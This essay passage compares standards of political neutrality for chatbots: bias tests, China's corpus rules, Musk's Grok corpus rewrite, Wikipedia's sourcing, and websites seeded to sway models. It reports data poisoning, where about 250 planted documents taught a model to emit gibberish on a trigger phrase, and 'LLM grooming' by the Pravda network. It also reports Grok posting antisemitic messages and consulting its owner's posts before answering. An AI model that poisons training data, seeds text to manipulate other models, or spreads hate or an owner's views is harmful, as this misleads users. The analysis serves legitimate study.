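Tests for political bias give very different results depending on who designs them. For its 2026 article "Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased? We tested them", the *Washington Post* asked leading chatbots questions on disputed political subjects and recorded whether each answer gave the left-leaning argument, the right-leaning one or both, which counted as balanced. By this measure, GPT-5.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, gave only the left-leaning argument 80% of the time.

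With each question, the *Post* told the chatbots to answer in no more than 30 words, write at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person, and not give "the essay" a title. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, removed these conditions step by step.

| Test conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning argument only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning argument only |
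|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Replication without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| The same, without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A chatbot limited to 30 words has little room to present two sides. The word "essay" also seemed to matter, perhaps because essays usually argue for one position, though that difference was within the margin of error. Some questions were also lopsided. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, and most Republicans wouldn't give the answer that the *Post* counted as right-leaning.

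Some lean remained after these changes. Under stricter scoring that considered framing and conclusions, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were at least slightly left of centre, though only 10.5% were solidly left. Claude favoured neither side in 81.1% of its answers. OpenAI and Anthropic made both the models under test and the two language models that did this scoring. The two scorers agreed on most answers, and one matched the *Post*'s own labels in 178 of 180 cases, so who made the scorers probably matters less than the choice of what to count. One reader of the replication pointed out that a chatbot could mention both sides every time, always recommend the left-wing policy, and still pass the *Post*'s test.

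Unusually for these disputes, the fringe-question rule ties balance to a population. It kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. The result would change with a different population. Conservatives in many countries support public health insurance, so an answer that is moderate in Toronto may look left-wing in Houston. A model trained on text from both places can't be in the middle for both sets of users.

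OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports a far smaller figure, estimating that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. The two figures are compatible because most of what people ask ChatGPT has nothing to do with politics. But OpenAI wrote the definition of bias it measured, and the GSA will write its own definition.

### China's rules for the corpus

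China regulates training data far more directly. Its interim measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and developers to improve the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. The American clause uses much the same vocabulary to describe training data.

A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, set numerical thresholds for these aims. Developers must sample each source of text and can't use a source if more than 5% of its sample is "illegal or harmful" information. Chinese internet rules define that information in 20 categories. Some are common in other countries' rules, such as pornography and incitement to violence. Others cover content that harms the nation's honour or undermines its unity, and headlines that wildly exaggerate. Once the corpus is complete, inspectors check at least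 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% must pass. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced TC260-003 in November 2025 and follows the same approach.

Because the 5% limit applies to whole sources, it can remove a great deal of harmless text. If a forum has 100,000 posts about farming and 6,000 that criticise the Communist Party, the critical posts make up 5.7% of the total, so the developer has to drop the whole forum. The same 6,000 posts would pass on a site with a million posts, so the rule also favours large general sites over small outspoken ones. An English-language developer's toxicity filter would instead judge each page separately.

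The 2024 document requires several sources for each language and a reasonable mixture of domestic and foreign text. It also forbids training on information that Chinese law requires networks to block. On its face, that would rule out the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which the government blocks. A developer could therefore meet the diversity requirement with a dozen sources that all follow the same censorship rules.

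The rules also cover answers. A service must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, but may refuse no more than 5% of a second set on subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes. A chatbot therefore has to give acceptable answers about politics instead of avoiding the subject. The easiest way to train such a model is to give it plenty of approved text.

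State bodies supply some of that text. In December 2023 an association overseen by the internet regulator released a Chinese corpus of about 50 billion tokens, and the website of the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, has built a collection of "mainstream values" text. The 50-billion-token corpus is about one three-hundredth the size of Apertus's training data, but it could still have an effect, since Waight and colleagues shifted a model's answers with only 6,400 scripted news stories.

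China's rules aim at the institutions of one jurisdiction and impose an ideal that the party has written. They don't aim at the Chinese people's opinions, since they exclude some text that Chinese people have written and believe.

### Musk's corpus and Wikipedia's sources

In June 2025 Musk wrote on X, the social network he owns, that his company xAI would use its Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain Grok on the result. He complained of "far too much garbage" in models trained on uncorrected data, and asked users to reply with facts that were politically incorrect but true.

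Musk described this as a plan for accuracy, so the stated target is the world as it is. But the method, in which a model alters the text that the next model learns from, is the one that *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* and similar projects use to instil an ideal. Grok learned from the corpus that Musk calls garbage, so it has no independent standard for finding the errors. Musk could supply one, as could the X users who answered his request, but those users are a self-selected group. A reader could check a single correction, such as a date, but checking the whole rewritten corpus would require xAI to publish it beside the original.

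A chatbot's owner can change its politics overnight without changing its training data, though the change may be cruder than the owner wanted. In July 2025 xAI changed Grok's standing instructions, and for about 16 hours the chatbot posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The company said the instructions had made Grok too ready to echo other users' posts and that the underlying model was not at fault. Days later, users found that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a contested question, and xAI changed the instructions again.

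Musk also attacked Wikipedia, which most developers train on. Its co-founder Larry Sanger has long accused it of a left-wing slant, and in 2025 Republican members of Congress wrote to the foundation that runs it demanding information about biased editing. That October, Musk's company xAI launched a rival, Grokipedia. Grok writes the articles, adapting many of them from Wikipedia.

Wikipedia defines neutrality as representing significant views in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources. Under the policy, a view's popularity among the public or Wikipedia's editors doesn't count. This is proportional match, with published sources as the target population, and anyone can test an article against it by collecting the sources and counting the views in them.

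The dispute is therefore mostly about which sources are reliable. Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of source ratings, decided by discussion. Fox News is rated generally unreliable on politics and science, while many mainstream newspapers are rated reliable. Critics on the right say this list causes Wikipedia's slant. Defenders reply that the ratings depend on each source's record of errors and corrections. Both sides can cite evidence, which makes this a better argument than one about "ideological dogmas". But even if editors applied the policy perfectly, Wikipedia would be a sample of what journalists and academics publish, and developers who train on it shouldn't treat it as a sample of public opinion.

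### Writing text for models to find

Some groups try to influence models by publishing websites for crawlers to collect, rather than going through developers or encyclopedias. In February 2024 the French agency Viginum described a network of websites, now usually known as the Pravda network, that republishes pro-Russian news in many languages. The sites attract few human readers but produced around 3.6 million articles in 2024. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project suggested that the articles were meant for language models, a tactic they called "LLM grooming". In a 2025 filing under the American law on foreign agents, the firm Clock Tower X described similar work for Israel, which included building websites to affect how GPT models frame their answers.

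The evidence that this works is mixed. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims about a third of the time when asked about them. A later study in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review* found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited the network's sites. The study suggested that chatbots cited the network mainly where reliable pages on a subject were scarce. Most of these answers drew on live web searches, so neither study shows much about training data.

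Seeding could work on training data too. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could teach a model to produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase. About the same number worked for models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on far more text. Planting an opinion is harder than planting a response that ordinary text never contradicts, so the finding doesn't prove that a few hundred articles could change how a model describes a war. But it is evidence against assuming that a small share of a huge corpus is harmless.

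Seeding exploits the first target, the web as it is. A developer with that target has no principled reason to leave out pages written for crawlers, since they are part of the web. Deduplication like that in FineWeb2 can help the seeders, because it can give extra weight to text that several sites have copied. To remove the network's pages, a developer has to judge why someone wrote them, and lists of suspect sites are imprecise, as Tilde's handling of Russian text showed.

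### What each standard measures against

| Contest | Target it appeals to | What it reaches | What neutrality means in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American contract clause | The world as it is, meaning what is true | Training in principle, answers in practice | Passing tests that the government chooses |
| FTC's proposed statement | The same | Deliberate steering by any method, including training | What users reasonably expect |
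| Colorado's original law | The world as it ought to be | Decisions made with AI | No disparate impact between groups |
| China's corpus rules | One state's institutions and approved values | Sources, corpus and answers | Too little banned content to disqualify a source |
| Musk's rewritten corpus | The world as it is, in name | The whole corpus | What Grok and its owner count as errors |
| Wikipedia's policy | Published knowledge | A source that most developers use | Proportion to views in reliable sources |
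| Seeded websites | None | Whatever crawlers and search tools collect | None claimed for the corpus |

Nearly everyone in these contests claims to be removing a distortion that someone else introduced. That claim is easiest to test when a rule specifies people or texts that a critic can count. Colorado's law required comparing outcomes between groups, and Wikipedia's policy requires comparing an article with its sources. Article 10 of the EU AI Act also specifies a population, the people a system will be used on, but only for high-risk systems.

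The FTC's standard could become testable in the same way, because users' expectations can be measured. The agency could ask a random sample of Americans how they think a chatbot answers politically contested questions, and whether they would want it to give the majority view, the expert view or both sides. Most people might expect the same thing, which would strengthen the FTC's case considerably. But expectations might also differ between Democrats and Republicans, and then the FTC would have to say whose expectations a model should meet.
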